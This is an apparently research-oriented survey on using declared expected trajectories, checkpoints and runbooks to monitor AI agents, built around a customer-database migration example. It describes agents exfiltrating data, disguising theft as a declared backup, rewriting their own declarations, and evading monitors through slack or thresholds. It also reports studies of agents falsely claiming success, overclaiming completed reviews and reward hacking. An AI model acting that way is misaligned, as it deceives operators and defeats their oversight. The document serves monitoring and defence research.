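# Declared expected trajectories as a baseline for detecting AI agent misbehaviour

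## Declared trajectories, drift and misbehaviour

An AI agent is a language model that acts through other software. It reads a task, issues a command, reads the result and issues the next command. Each command is a tool call, such as a database query, a file write or a message to another program. The model only produces text. The code that runs between one model response and the next carries out each call and feeds the result back. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) calls this code the harness. A long task can take hundreds of calls, some of them hard to undo.

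A declared expected trajectory is a statement, written by the agent or its operator before a task starts, of the intermediate states the work should pass through. A monitor, which is a program outside the agent that reads the harness's record, compares the work with this statement and alerts a person when they differ. This is meant to catch an agent that has started doing something its operator would object to, even if no single tool call breaks a rule.

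Suppose a company has an agent move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The job takes about 400 tool calls, in 8 phases of 50. The agent surveys the old tables, builds matching tables in the new database, copies a test batch, copies the full set of records over three phases, compares the two databases, and switches the company's applications to the new one.

A run is one execution of this task from start to finish, and the trajectory is the sequence of actions the agent takes and states it produces. The declaration is a statement, fixed before the task starts, of the states, actions or resource use to expect. The declarer is whoever writes it, which can be the acting agent, a separate planning model or the human operator. For the migration, the declaration might say that a test batch in the new database will match the old one by call 150, and list the machines the agent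 will contact. The test batch is a checkpoint, a declared intermediate state that someone can check from evidence the agent does not control. Here they can query both databases directly. The agent's own report that the batch matched would not count as such evidence. Shah and Kathrotia have harness code write every record to a store the agent cannot modify, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

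The declarer fixes a declaration D before call 1. The harness records evidence x_t about each call t, and the monitor computes a score d_t for how far x_t lies from D. The monitor then combines d_1, ..., d_t into a running statistic and raises an alarm the first time that statistic passes a threshold. An off-plan call is a tool call that falls outside what the declaration contains for the current phase but isn't forbidden outright. A single off-plan call rarely means much, but an increase from one per phase up to call 200 to six per phase after that means more. Such a lasting change in how often or how far a run deviates is called drift, and the running statistic is meant to detect it.

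### Why not simply read the log?

AI agents are doing too much work for people to check, and the tasks are getting too long. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the set of tasks then in use. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure. A time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. METR adds that agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, so the log of a long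 task can be complete well before a skilled person could have done the work.

If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per tool call, the migration alone would take 200 minutes to read, and a company with fifty such runs a day would need about twenty people who did nothing else. Even then the reading might not help much. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of multi-agent runs known to have failed, on which the best of three initial automated methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, reaches a compatible view: a detailed log may not supply enough evidence, and conclusions drawn from logs need reference criteria. To judge the migration from its log, a reviewer therefore has to know what the migration should have looked like.

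### Three things to compare a run with

One candidate for the baseline is the agent's own past behaviour. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) adapts to agents a technique that corporate security teams already apply to human users. An analyser keeps a statistical model of each agent's normal behaviour over a rolling window (24 hours is recommended) and a 90-day reference window. The model covers measures such as events per minute, the mix of activities, the range of tools and the cost per task. The analyser gives each new event a deviation score between 0 and 1. In Sharif's worked example, a shopping agent makes 95% of its payments through one payment system, mostly for sums around $40, at about 8 events a minute. An attacker plants instructions in its input, and within 30 seconds the agent produces 15 events, all attempts to send $5,000 through a different system to a recipient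 it has never paid. Every component of the score jumps, and the analyser recommends suspending the agent.

That seems a good fit for an agent that does the same job every day, but the migration happens only once. Compared with 90 days of routine maintenance, an honest migration would look like theft, because the agent reads the whole customer table and writes it somewhere new. A rolling baseline also comes to include the behaviour it is meant to judge. An adversary can exploit this by shifting the agent's conduct a little at a time until harmful conduct looks normal, which Sharif calls baseline poisoning. The proposed remedies are the longer window and comparison with a group of similar agents, but a one-off task may have neither. The draft also acknowledges that the method cannot detect malicious conduct that always stays within the baseline.

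A fixed list of rules needs no history. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual mechanism, a reference monitor, citing Anderson (1972). The monitor holds each tool call before it executes, computes the state the call would produce, applies a policy to that state, and either lets the call through or blocks it and returns an explanation to the agent. Rules suit actions the operator would forbid in every run, such as deleting the old database. They handle timing and proportion much less well. Copying 10,000 customer records is the purpose of phase 5 but makes no sense in phase 8, when the agent should only be switching applications over. An operator could write separate rules for each phase, but those rules would amount to a declaration for this task.

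Only the declaration provides an expectation for this particular task that is available even when nobody has performed the task before and is fixed before the behaviour it is used to judge. The timing matters because explanations are easy to produce afterwards. An agent that opens a connection to an unfamiliar server at call 300 can probably give a plausible reason at call 301, but it can no longer add the connection to a declaration that the operator locked before call 1.

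But a declaration also has a weakness that the other two baselines mostly avoid, because the expectations it records may come from the agent under supervision. A learned baseline is based on what agents did, and a rule list on what the operator forbids.

### Deviation and misbehaviour

A deviation is any difference between the run and the declaration, innocent or not. Misbehaviour is conduct the operator did not authorise and would object to, whether or not it deviates from anything. The monitor measures deviation, while the operator cares about misbehaviour. The migration can combine them in four ways:

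- On plan and harmless: the agent passes each checkpoint, contacts only the declared machines and finishes in about 400 calls.
- Off plan and harmless: the network connection fails in phase 5. The agent spends twelve calls finding and repairing the fault, none of which the declaration contains, and then goes back to copying.
- Off plan and harmful: in phase 5 the agent copies the records to the new database and, with one extra call, to storage outside the company.
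- On plan and harmful: the declaration lists a "backup" to that same outside storage in phase 3. Nobody questions it, and the agent makes the backup exactly as declared.

A monitor that only counts off-plan calls will rank the repaired network fault above the theft, because the repair took twelve such calls and the theft took one. The score therefore has to reflect the kind of call as well as the number. A false alarm is one raised on a run whose behaviour is consistent with the declaration, so an alarm over the repair is false if the declaration allowed for a dozen repair calls. If it allowed for none, the deviation is real, but investigating it still wastes someone's time.

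The declared backup is a harder problem because the run matches the declaration exactly. Every score is zero, and better statistics would not change that. Protection has to come from a rule outside the declaration or from someone who reads the declaration and objects. Some experimental evidence suggests that reading helps. In *Intent Contracts* (2026), unauthorised actions occurred in 10 of 96 runs when agents were told to state their intent but nobody read it, and in 2 of 96 when a reviewer saw it.

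*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that even a better monitor could not measure misbehaviour directly. A system can predict that a call will go over budget and later confirm whether it did. It can also estimate whether a call matches what a person intended, but no later observation can show whether the estimate was right, because the person's state of mind is unobservable. The paper therefore recommends that systems report a plain pass or fail for conformity to rules and, under a separate label, an openly uncertain estimate for intent. The argument is perhaps too pessimistic about the migration, where the operator can look at the outside copy and object to it. But that takes a person's judgement about a particular act, which the monitor cannot compute from the declaration and the record, so an alarm is best treated as a request for that judgement.

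### Where the idea comes from

Researchers in automated planning and robotics have long compared plans with events, a practice called execution monitoring. In their foreword to the *Proceedings of the 3rd Workshop on Integrated Planning, Acting, and Execution*, Roberts, Vaquero and colleagues (2019) write that "reality rarely proceeds according to the plan or the model" and ask how a system should update its beliefs after a surprise and when it should repair a plan or make a new one. The volume includes a paper by Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila on monitoring numeric expectations and one by Agrawal and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on a scheduler for the Mars 2020 rover. The scheduler paper already contains most of the idea discussed here. Engineers compute a nominal schedule in advance and use it to predict the battery charge at one fixed moment. During execution, the scheduler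 may swap in a longer and more demanding activity only if the charge at that moment would stay at or above the predicted value.

If the rover's battery runs low, operators attribute it to a bad estimate or an activity that ran long, not to misbehaviour by the rover, and make a new schedule. Declarations for AI agents use the same comparison, but the agent, or whoever has tampered with its instructions, may have an incentive to evade detection.

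Such proposals for AI agents date back at least to July 2025, and they vary mainly in how much they require someone to declare. Some require a standing policy. In *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (2025), each agent discloses a signed, machine-readable list of its constraints before it joins a workflow, and that list becomes the baseline for evaluating its later behaviour. *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) expresses the deployer's intent as a formal specification of goals, forbidden actions, and thresholds for cost, time or resource use that trigger extra oversight. Auditing software checks every decision and tool call against this specification. *AgenticOS* (2026) requires the agent to submit a manifest, and uses "intent drift" to mean a mismatch between the manifest and the agent's actual objective, such as when an agent that claims to analyse data contains code to scan the network.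 Drift in the statistical sense concerns only the observable record. These documents set goals and limits, but they are less suited to specifying the order of steps, such as that the test batch comes before the full copy.

Other proposals ask for a declaration at every step. Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes that an agent state at each action what it believes it is doing, its reasoning and its confidence. In *EPISTEME* (2026), the agent cannot run a shell command without giving a type and a reason. The harness compares the workspace before and after the command, checks the declaration against the effects and logs each problem as a finding. These declarations are precise, but each covers only one step. An agent that drifts from the migration could declare every step of the detour accurately and produce no findings.

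A few works cover a task from start to finish. Two are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that are not endorsed as standards. *AIDP* (Vandoulas, 2026) describes a verifiable chain from declared intent through authority and execution to attested observation. *AICP* (2026), which is for agents that operate computing infrastructure, covers the steps from intent and exact plan to verified outcome and recovery.

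*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes the most developed system. The agent writes its plan as a graph in which nodes are states and transitions are tool calls, each with a condition for when the agent may make it. An automated verifier checks the plan against the operator's policy before the agent makes any call. For example, it would reject a plan that cancels an airline reservation without the required check for flights already flown. During the run, the plan only guides the agent, which remains free to choose its tool calls, but a separate monitor blocks calls that would violate the policy or a tool's own requirements. Across 207 tasks and four models, He and colleagues found no violations, while competing methods had conformance rates of at most 93%.

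In its normal mode, *Soteria* allows an off-plan call that breaks no rule. In an optional strict mode, the agent cannot make off-plan calls at all. Neither mode treats deviation as evidence. The declared-trajectory method allows off-plan calls but counts them and checks whether they are becoming more frequent or more serious.

### Three conditions

The declaration must first be specific enough to be broken, or that count gives no information about misbehaviour. A promise to migrate the records carefully is compatible with all four cases above. Slack, meaning whatever a declaration permits beyond what the honest task needs, can also permit misbehaviour. For example, if the declaration permits contact with any server, the copy to outside storage complies with it.

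Second, the operator must know how much honest runs vary. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own plans without enforcing them, and on three benchmarks only 22–45% of runs kept the declared structure. If most honest runs break their declarations, a break on its own is weak evidence of misbehaviour, and the monitor needs an estimate of what amount or kind of deviation would be unusual. This conflicts with the demand for specificity, because a more specific declaration gives honest agents more ways to break it. The method's main selling point is that it can be used on tasks nobody has performed before, but those tasks have no earlier runs from which to estimate honest variation, so the estimate has to come from rehearsals or from other tasks that may not be similar.

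Third, the declarer must not control the standard it is judged by. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) derives its trusted specification from the organisation, the agent's role and its developer. A lower-priority source may fill in what a higher one leaves open but may not authorise what the higher one prohibits. The user's request is judged against the specification and is not part of it. The paper is concerned with untrusted users, but the same ordering would suit an agent that writes its own declaration. The agent could choose the order in which to copy the tables, within limits set by the operator, but could not authorise itself to make an outside backup. Without such limits, an agent that can also rewrite its declaration at call 250 could do anything with the records without deviating from it.

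## Deciding what to declare and who declares it

An operator can declare each call an agent is expected to make during a migration, or only that the migration will finish by Friday. Most practical declarations need to mix formats, because each format misses some misbehaviour that another would reveal.

### From exact steps to loose limits

The strictest format is an ordered list of actions. A breach occurs when a listed action is missing from the harness's log or out of order. Applied literally, the list forbids every retry and every harmless swap, such as copying the orders table before the addresses table. Oota and colleagues used a looser rule, which allows extra actions between the declared steps as long as every step they could score appears in the declared order. In one of their household simulations, an agent declared six steps for moving two pillows to a sofa and took twelve actions.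 The looser rule suits the way agents work, but it also lets an agent steal something between two declared steps without disturbing the order.

A list of tool names is even weaker. *ToolContractGate* (2026) points out that an operator may approve a tool's name while the tool's interface, required access or declared side effects change. Even if the tool stays the same, "copy records" could mean copying them to the new database or to outside storage, so each entry needs to specify a target.

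A state machine constrains the order of phases but not the order of steps within them. The declarer lists the phases, the permitted moves between them and the checks that must pass before each move. A plan can also branch. In an airline example from He and colleagues, the agent cancels a booking if it was made within the last 24 hours and otherwise declines. A breach is an attempt to make an unlisted move or to move on after a failed check. The format wrongly stops an honest agent that needs a route nobody foresaw, such as going back from phase 6 to rebuild a table with a column that is too short. It also misses anything the agent does inside a phase, unless the declarer restricts tools and targets there.

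Checkpoints specify conditions that must hold at certain points, but not how the agent reaches them. In *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026), designers write an action's expected effects as pairs of names and values, such as "records in the new database: 10,000". The planner computes the values in advance, a monitor compares them with the environment afterwards, and any mismatch counts as a breach. An honest agent fails the check if the declared value was wrong, for example because the old database contained duplicates that the new one rejects. Misconduct that doesn't affect the checked values goes undetected.

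Some conditions cover the whole run. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write them in a logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", applied to facts that software can test: the tool called, its arguments, the number of calls and the tokens used. Their monitor distinguishes a permanent violation from an obligation that is still open. A single write to the old database permanently violates the rule "never write to the old database". The rule "check every batch after copying it" creates an open obligation after each copy, which becomes a violation if the run ends without the check. A monitor that ignored this difference would raise an alarm every time a batch was copied. Xiao and colleagues also separate what the agent must do from what its environment must supply, so an outage of the old server need not be treated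 as a violation by the agent.

Resource limits are looser again. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe two agents that fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification, ran undetected for eleven days and left a $47,000 bill. The contract they propose has seven parts: inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource budgets, a time limit, success criteria and conditions for termination. Their monitor can summarise consumption as

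u(t) = max( elapsed time / time limit, max over i of c_i(t) / b_i ),

where c_i(t) is the amount of resource i used by time t and b_i is its budget. If the migration has used 60% of its time, 45% of its tokens and 90% of its permitted record reads, u is 0.9.

Software learns how many tokens a model call used only when the call ends, so it can prevent the next call but can't stop one that is using too many. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor halted it. On 70 programming problems, agents with contracts used 90% fewer tokens on average than agents without them. They solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for agents without contracts, but the difference was not statistically significant. The contracts also allowed at most three rounds of revision instead of six, so the drop in token use can't all be attributed to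 the token budget. A resource count is easy to collect and hard to dispute, but it is weak evidence of misbehaviour because it doesn't show purpose. An honest agent on a slow network may exceed its limit, and a dishonest agent that needs only one small call may stay within it.

Limits on access can be so loose that they exclude nothing. *Drift Detection*, the documentation for software that checks agents' tool calls, describes a classifier that looks for keywords in the declared purpose of a session. "Read" permits only reading, "update" also permits writing, and "manage" permits everything, so nothing an agent did after declaring "manage the customer migration" would count as a deviation. If no keyword matches, the software doesn't check for anomalies.

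Finally, a declarer can give probability ranges for the next event. For phase 5 these might be 75–90% for a copy, 10–20% for a check and at most 5% for anything else. No single call can breach such a range, so a monitor has to gather evidence over many calls. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) notes that an existing contract framework treats minor violations as early signs of drift. It also warns that probabilities become outdated when the environment changes or when the model's randomness produces plans nobody has seen. An honest agent in unusual conditions will appear to be misbehaving. A single theft could also go unnoticed, because in a phase of 50 calls it is only 2% of them, within the 5% allowed for anything else.

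### Actions or states of the world

An agent's expected trajectory can be declared as a list of steps it will take or as checkpoints that describe the state of the world afterwards. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, prefer checkpoints. In their example, a user postpones a briefing by a day, so the calendar entry and the team announcement must change but a flight booking must not. A list of steps would leave out the flight, because the agent isn't supposed to do anything to it.

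The TaskVM system records a desired state, a preserved state and an observed state. It counts a task as complete only if fresh screenshots satisfy both the desired and the preserved state. It also requires visible evidence that the agent made the change, so an agent gets no credit for a value that was already correct. On 36 test tasks, TaskVM met every applicable condition in 21, compared with 18 for an agent working directly from screenshots and 17 for one that first planned in words. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent. A gap of three or four tasks is weak evidence that TaskVM is better, and the separate verifier ran on the same model as the agent, so the two could make the same mistakes. The baselines' failures are more informative. The direct agent often stopped before an application had saved its changes, and the planning agent altered neighbouring fields when it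 replanned. Declaring the desired and preserved states can expose both errors without specifying the steps an agent must take.

But the final state may not show how the agent reached it. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined customer-service runs that a benchmark had scored as successes. In *Beyond Task Completion*, they report that 27–78% of these runs contained a violation, such as an action against company policy or a false statement about that policy. The range is rough because a language model did much of the judging and the benchmark itself had faults. In the migration, copying data to outside storage changes neither database, so it would pass every checkpoint.

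The order of steps can matter too. *Agents as Software* (2026) argues that before a high-impact action, the record must show that the agent met the required conditions in order, not just that the right facts are present. An agent that switches the applications over and then compares the databases ends in the same state as one that compares first, but in the meantime the company has been serving customers from an unchecked database. The declaration for the migration therefore needs to specify the states it should produce, which tools the agent should use on which targets, and a fixed order for the phases.

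### Runbooks that check before moving on

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *StateM*, built a system that enforces such an order while leaving the agent free within each phase. A text file called a runbook lists the phases, the permitted moves between them, and each phase's instructions and exit checks. When the agent asks to move, StateM does the following:

1. It confirms that the runbook contains the move.
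2. It runs the exit checks for the current phase.
3. It saves progress.
4. It runs any checks specific to this move.
5. It commits the move and logs it.
6. It loads the instructions for the new phase.

If a required check fails before step 5, the run stays in its current phase and the log shows the failure. The agent can fix the problem and try again. StateM cannot undo the agent's effects on other systems, so a faulty test batch stays in the new database until someone removes it. The main benefit for a monitor is that it can read the run's phase directly instead of inferring it from the tool calls.

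Qin and colleagues rank the checks by the strength of their evidence. The stronger checks are commands or file tests that the host computer runs itself, and explicit approval from a person. The weaker ones are checklists, which rest on the agent's own word, and reviews by a language model, which offer a second opinion. Their sample runbook for programming shows how easily a runbook can end up relying on the weaker kinds. To leave the execution phase, the agent ticks boxes stating that it ran the tests and changed no unrelated files. The only exit check the host evaluates by itself is whether a progress file, written by the agent, exists and is not empty. A dishonest agent could get through the whole runbook by ticking boxes, except for one manual review of the plan.

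Good checks can make an agent much more competent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 92.1% with StateM, compared with a published 83.1% without it. In one task, setting up a web server, the agent failed all five attempts until the runbook required it to push a change and fetch the result from the live server before finishing. It then succeeded in all five. Badly placed checks can make performance worse. Qin and colleagues also wrote runbooks for six families of business tasks, and in the first round of tests the agent scored lower with the runbook than without it in two of the families. They attribute this to controls at the wrong points. The scores also do not measure honesty. In a later submission of 445 trials, reviewers flagged nine for possible reward hacking (earning the score without doing the task as intended), and Qin and colleagues agreed that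 four should not count.

### Evidence the agent cannot write

Agents often report success after failing. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing messages with the final database state in simulated customer service tasks. Agents falsely claimed success at the end of 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs. In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, the share was 3%, although the tasks also differed in other ways. Asking another language model to judge the transcript helped little, because confident closing language swayed the judges.

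*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found the same behaviour in review work. Agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these incomplete runs ended with a claim of full review or no mention of the gap. In the robot tasks of *RUIBench* (2026), the agents Claude Code and Codex claimed completion at the end of 82.1% and 70.9% of their failed episodes, respectively. A fresh judge that saw only the final images the agents had already received recognised most of the false claims, so the agents had the evidence but did not use it. Agents can make such claims and omissions without bad intent, but an agent with bad intent would have more reason to make them.

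Checking the result directly works better. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), comparing the required end condition with the actual state cut incorrect final claims by about 28 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs. A tool's reply can't replace this check, because a device can acknowledge a command that has no effect, as Li, Liang and colleagues point out in *ADF-EA* (2026). Their contracts specify which observations count as evidence for each effect, and treat three situations differently. In the migration, a count of 9,000 where the operator declared 10,000 would be a deviation. A server that doesn't answer the count query would call for another query before anyone blames the agent. If a table passed its check in phase 2 but disappeared by phase 5, the next step would be to find out who removed it.

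A row count from the database server is a good start, since the agent cannot edit the server's answer. But the agent can write rows, so if it lost 1,000 customers, it could add 1,000 blank ones and pass. A checksum, a short value computed from the records' contents, is much harder to match this way. The monitor should request the checksum through an account the agent cannot use and compare it with one the operator computed before call 1. It also has to convert both sets of records to a common format first, or a legitimate change in how the new database stores dates will fail the check. Plausible errors need this care because agents often miss them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked reasonable.

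### The agent, a separate planner or the operator

The acting agent knows most about how it will work and can draft a declaration in seconds. But it also has the most to hide if something has gone wrong with it. It can describe data theft as a backup or declare looser limits than it needs, so the operator must read the declaration closely enough to notice. The next section covers how well agents forecast their own behaviour.

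A separate planner can write the declaration from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything else. Instructions that an attacker plants in a customer's record can then change the agent's behaviour but not the declaration. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested a narrow version of this, in which a model read the description of an office task and predicted which of 15 permissions the task required. On 100 test tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42% and withheld a necessary one in 11%. A much smaller model trained for the purpose had rates of 23% and 21%. Neither met Noyan's standard for deployment, and Noyan warns that a poisoned task description will make the classifier grant too much.

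Those errors occur because the planner lacks information about the system. The instruction "move our customer records to the new database" doesn't specify how many tables there are or which applications use them. Tailoring permissions to the task still helped substantially. In Noyan's data, limits by department removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted permissions, and adding the task-specific model raised this to 84.4%, although the figure also counts necessary permissions that the model wrongly removed.

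Having a machine write the plan costs little money, but the results can be inaccurate. With the small model GPT-5.4-mini, He and colleagues' system raised the cost of an airline task from about 3 cents to 12.5, because it wrote a new plan at every turn. On tasks with a single request, like the migration, it cost 3.3 cents, compared with 4.5 for an unguarded agent. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) compared ways of writing access rules and found that a language model working directly got fewer than one in six of 372 policies fully right, mostly because it produced no usable rule. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which people correct the rules for ten tasks and use some of them as examples for the rest, but it notes that the resulting rules can still be too strict or too permissive.

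The operator knows what the company would object to, which neither model can be sure of, but usually doesn't know how many calls a job takes. An operator who wants a private copy of the customer list could also declare one as part of the job, so a second person should approve any declaration that allows sensitive data to be moved. The biggest drawback is the time it takes to write the rules. He and colleagues spent a few hours formalising the rules for each of their three benchmarks, with 24 to 41 rules apiece, and still found mistakes later. They could reuse those rules across tasks, but a few hours spent writing rules for a single migration would be about as long as the 200 minutes needed to read the whole log.

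It therefore makes sense to divide the work. The operator writes the prohibitions and resource limits, which other jobs can share, and names the systems involved. A separate planner drafts the phases from the request and that list of systems. The acting agent then proposes changes, which the operator reviews. This would help with the declared backup, because a planner that had never seen the agent's reasoning would have no reason to include outside storage, so the agent's addition would stand out. The draft is only a proposal until the operator approves it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) similarly treats a plan as a list of steps, expected side effects and checkpoints that does not itself authorise anyone to carry them out.

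### The migration's declaration

Suppose the old database holds 30,000 customer records in 12 tables, and three applications use it. The company stops changes to the records during the job. The operator approves the following declaration and locks it before call 1.

| Phase and calls | Permitted tools and targets | Checkpoint at the end of the phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Survey (1–50) | Read table definitions and up to 500 records in the old database | The agent's inventory matches the 12 tables in the old server's catalogue |
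| 2. Build (51–100) | Read table definitions in the old database; create tables in the new one | The new server's catalogue shows 12 matching tables with no records |
| 3. Test (101–150) | Create test tables in the new database; copy 500 records into them from the old one | The checksum of the 500 test records matches the originals |
| 4. Copy (151–200) | Copy records from the old database to the new one; count records in both | 10,000 records in the new database, with matching checksums |
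| 5. Copy (201–250) | As in phase 4 | 20,000 records, with matching checksums |
| 6. Copy (251–300) | As in phase 4 | 30,000 records, with matching checksums |
| 7. Compare (301–350) | Count records, compute checksums and read up to 500 records in each database | All 12 tables match, and the new database is unchanged since checkpoint 6 |
| 8. Switch (351–400) | Change the connection settings of the three applications and restart them | The servers' connection logs show all three applications on the new database and none on the old one |

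The monitor collects the evidence for every checkpoint through its own read-only accounts. At each checkpoint, it also confirms that the old database's contents and both servers' user accounts and permissions are the same as before call 1.

The resource limits for the whole run are:

- 440 tool calls, where the operator expects 400
- 150 minutes, where the operator expects about 133
- 4.4 million tokens, where the operator expects 4 million
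- 35,000 customer records read from the old database, where the operator expects 31,500

The margins of 10–13% are close to the 10–15% reserve that Ye and Tan suggest for work shared among several agents. They would also allow the agent to read 3,500 records for some other purpose without exceeding the limit.

The agent must never:

- change or delete anything in the old database
- send customer records anywhere except the new database
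- create accounts or change permissions
- alter the monitor, its records or this declaration

The harness blocks these actions and alerts a person at once, instead of counting them as off-plan calls. Without the second prohibition, the theft in phase 5 would count as a single off-plan call, which the operator could easily overlook.

Lastly, the operator declares that at most 5% of calls will be off-plan, a figure assumed for this example and not measured. The limit applies to the underlying rate, so it allows an average of up to 20 off-plan calls in a run of 400, or 2.5 in each phase of 50. A single phase can exceed that average even when the underlying rate is within the limit. If each call independently had exactly a 5% chance of being off-plan, a phase would contain three or more off-plan calls about 46% of the time.

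Legitimate off-plan calls also tend to come in bursts. The twelve calls that repaired the network fault would make up 3% of the run but 24% of phase 5. The operator could allow for them by adding diagnostic tools to phases 4 to 6, but a misbehaving agent could then use those tools without going off plan.

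## How far honest agents stray from plans and forecasts

The migration's declaration limits off-plan calls to 5%, but that figure is a guess. If honest agents go off plan in only 1% of their calls, a dishonest agent could do so several times as often without exceeding the limit, and if honest agents go off plan in 10%, almost every honest run will exceed it. The best evidence on ordinary deviation comes from programming, where researchers have compared thousands of runs with plans and have asked agents to forecast their own time, token use and success.

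### Scoring a run against a four-phase plan

The largest of these studies, *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for programming agents that fix reported bugs. SWE-agent's standard instructions contain an unenforced four-phase plan: navigate to the faulty code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch.

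Liu and colleagues tested four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) under eight settings. These were the standard plan, the standard plan repeated every five steps, no plan, and five altered plans. The altered plans left out reproduction, left out validation, added runs of the project's existing tests, added a summary of changes, or put patching before reproduction. Most runs were on 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports.

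Software assigned each action to a phase by fixed rules. For example, an edit to the application's code counts as patching, and a new test written before any such edit counts as reproduction. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the software's labels, and the three sets of labels agreed almost perfectly. Each run then received three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Coverage** is the share of the planned phases that appear in the run at least once.
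- **Order** is the largest number of planned phases whose first appearances follow the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- **Fidelity** is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined. It falls when the agent does a kind of work that the plan leaves out.

The overall score is their geometric mean, (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

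One failed run can be scored by hand. The agent wrote and ran reproduction tests in steps 1–4, looked through the code in steps 5–7, first tried to patch it at step 8 and began validating at step 10. All four phases appear, so coverage is 1. In the planned order, the phases first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence has three steps, such as 1, 8, 10, so order is 3/4. If no action fell outside the four phases, fidelity is 1 and the overall score is 0.75^(1/3), or 0.91. In another failed run, the agent went straight from navigation to a patch and submitted it untested. Coverage and order are both 0.5, so the score is 0.63 if fidelity is again 1.

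The scores are better for comparing models than for detecting data theft, because fidelity counts kinds of work rather than individual calls. If the migration agent copied records to outside storage once, it would add a ninth kind of work to the eight declared phases, giving a fidelity of 8/9 and an overall score of 0.96. A hundred such copies would give the same scores, so a monitor also needs to count off-plan calls.

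### Good and bad reasons for leaving the plan

The table shows the scores when the harness repeated the plan every five steps. The first three columns of scores cover only the runs that solved their problem.

| Model | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall, solved | Overall, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
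| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

All four models solved more problems with the reminders, but only DeepSeek-V3's compliance improved, while the other models' stayed about the same. An operator could similarly repeat the declaration for the current phase every few calls during the migration. The rehearsals would need the same reminders, because reminders can change how the agent behaves.

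Devstral-small went through every phase of the plan in order but also did work the plan didn't include, while DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but skipped parts of it. A single limit on "deviation" would not distinguish added work from skipped work.

Some departures from the plan were sensible. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing the bug on easy problems, where the bug report often gave the fault's location, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. As a result, it complied slightly more in unsolved runs than in solved ones under the standard plan, although the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.285). Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied significantly more in solved runs, but DeepSeek-V3 did not (p = 0.60). Compliance is therefore an unreliable guide even to success, which is much closer to the plan's purpose than honesty is.

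GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small also ran the project's existing tests, which is good practice but was not in the standard plan. When Liu and colleagues added those tests to the plan, both models' fidelity rose to 1.00, so the earlier, lower scores came from an omission in the plan. Operators should expect similar omissions in their first draft of a declaration, and it is much better to find them in a rehearsal than in deployment.

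Removing the plan lowered the success rate of every model, so plans were useful even to agents that followed them loosely. But each model also solved some problems only without the plan, and between 4 and 16 of these per model remained after the researchers allowed for random variation between runs. In the cases they inspected, the agent had obeyed the instruction to reproduce the bug, written a faulty test, and then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. (The researchers suspect that some of the successes without a plan came from memorised solutions.)

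Low scores can also come from malfunction. When the plan included a summary, DeepSeek-R1 produced badly formatted tool calls on 413 problems, and many of its runs ended before the later phases. A monitor that checks only for missing phases can't distinguish an agent that broke down from one that chose to do something else.

Results varied even when the model, plan and problem stayed the same. Over three attempts at each problem under the standard plan, GPT-5 mini succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 19% of problems, and DeepSeek-R1 for 42%. One rehearsal of the migration would therefore show very little of the range of honest behaviour.

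### Harder tasks and newer models

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that models are less likely to have seen in training, compliance fell by an average of 13%. The agents spent more of their effort alternating between navigation and patching, and often did not reach validation. The figure comes from only 31 problems, because the researchers excluded any that none of the models could solve.

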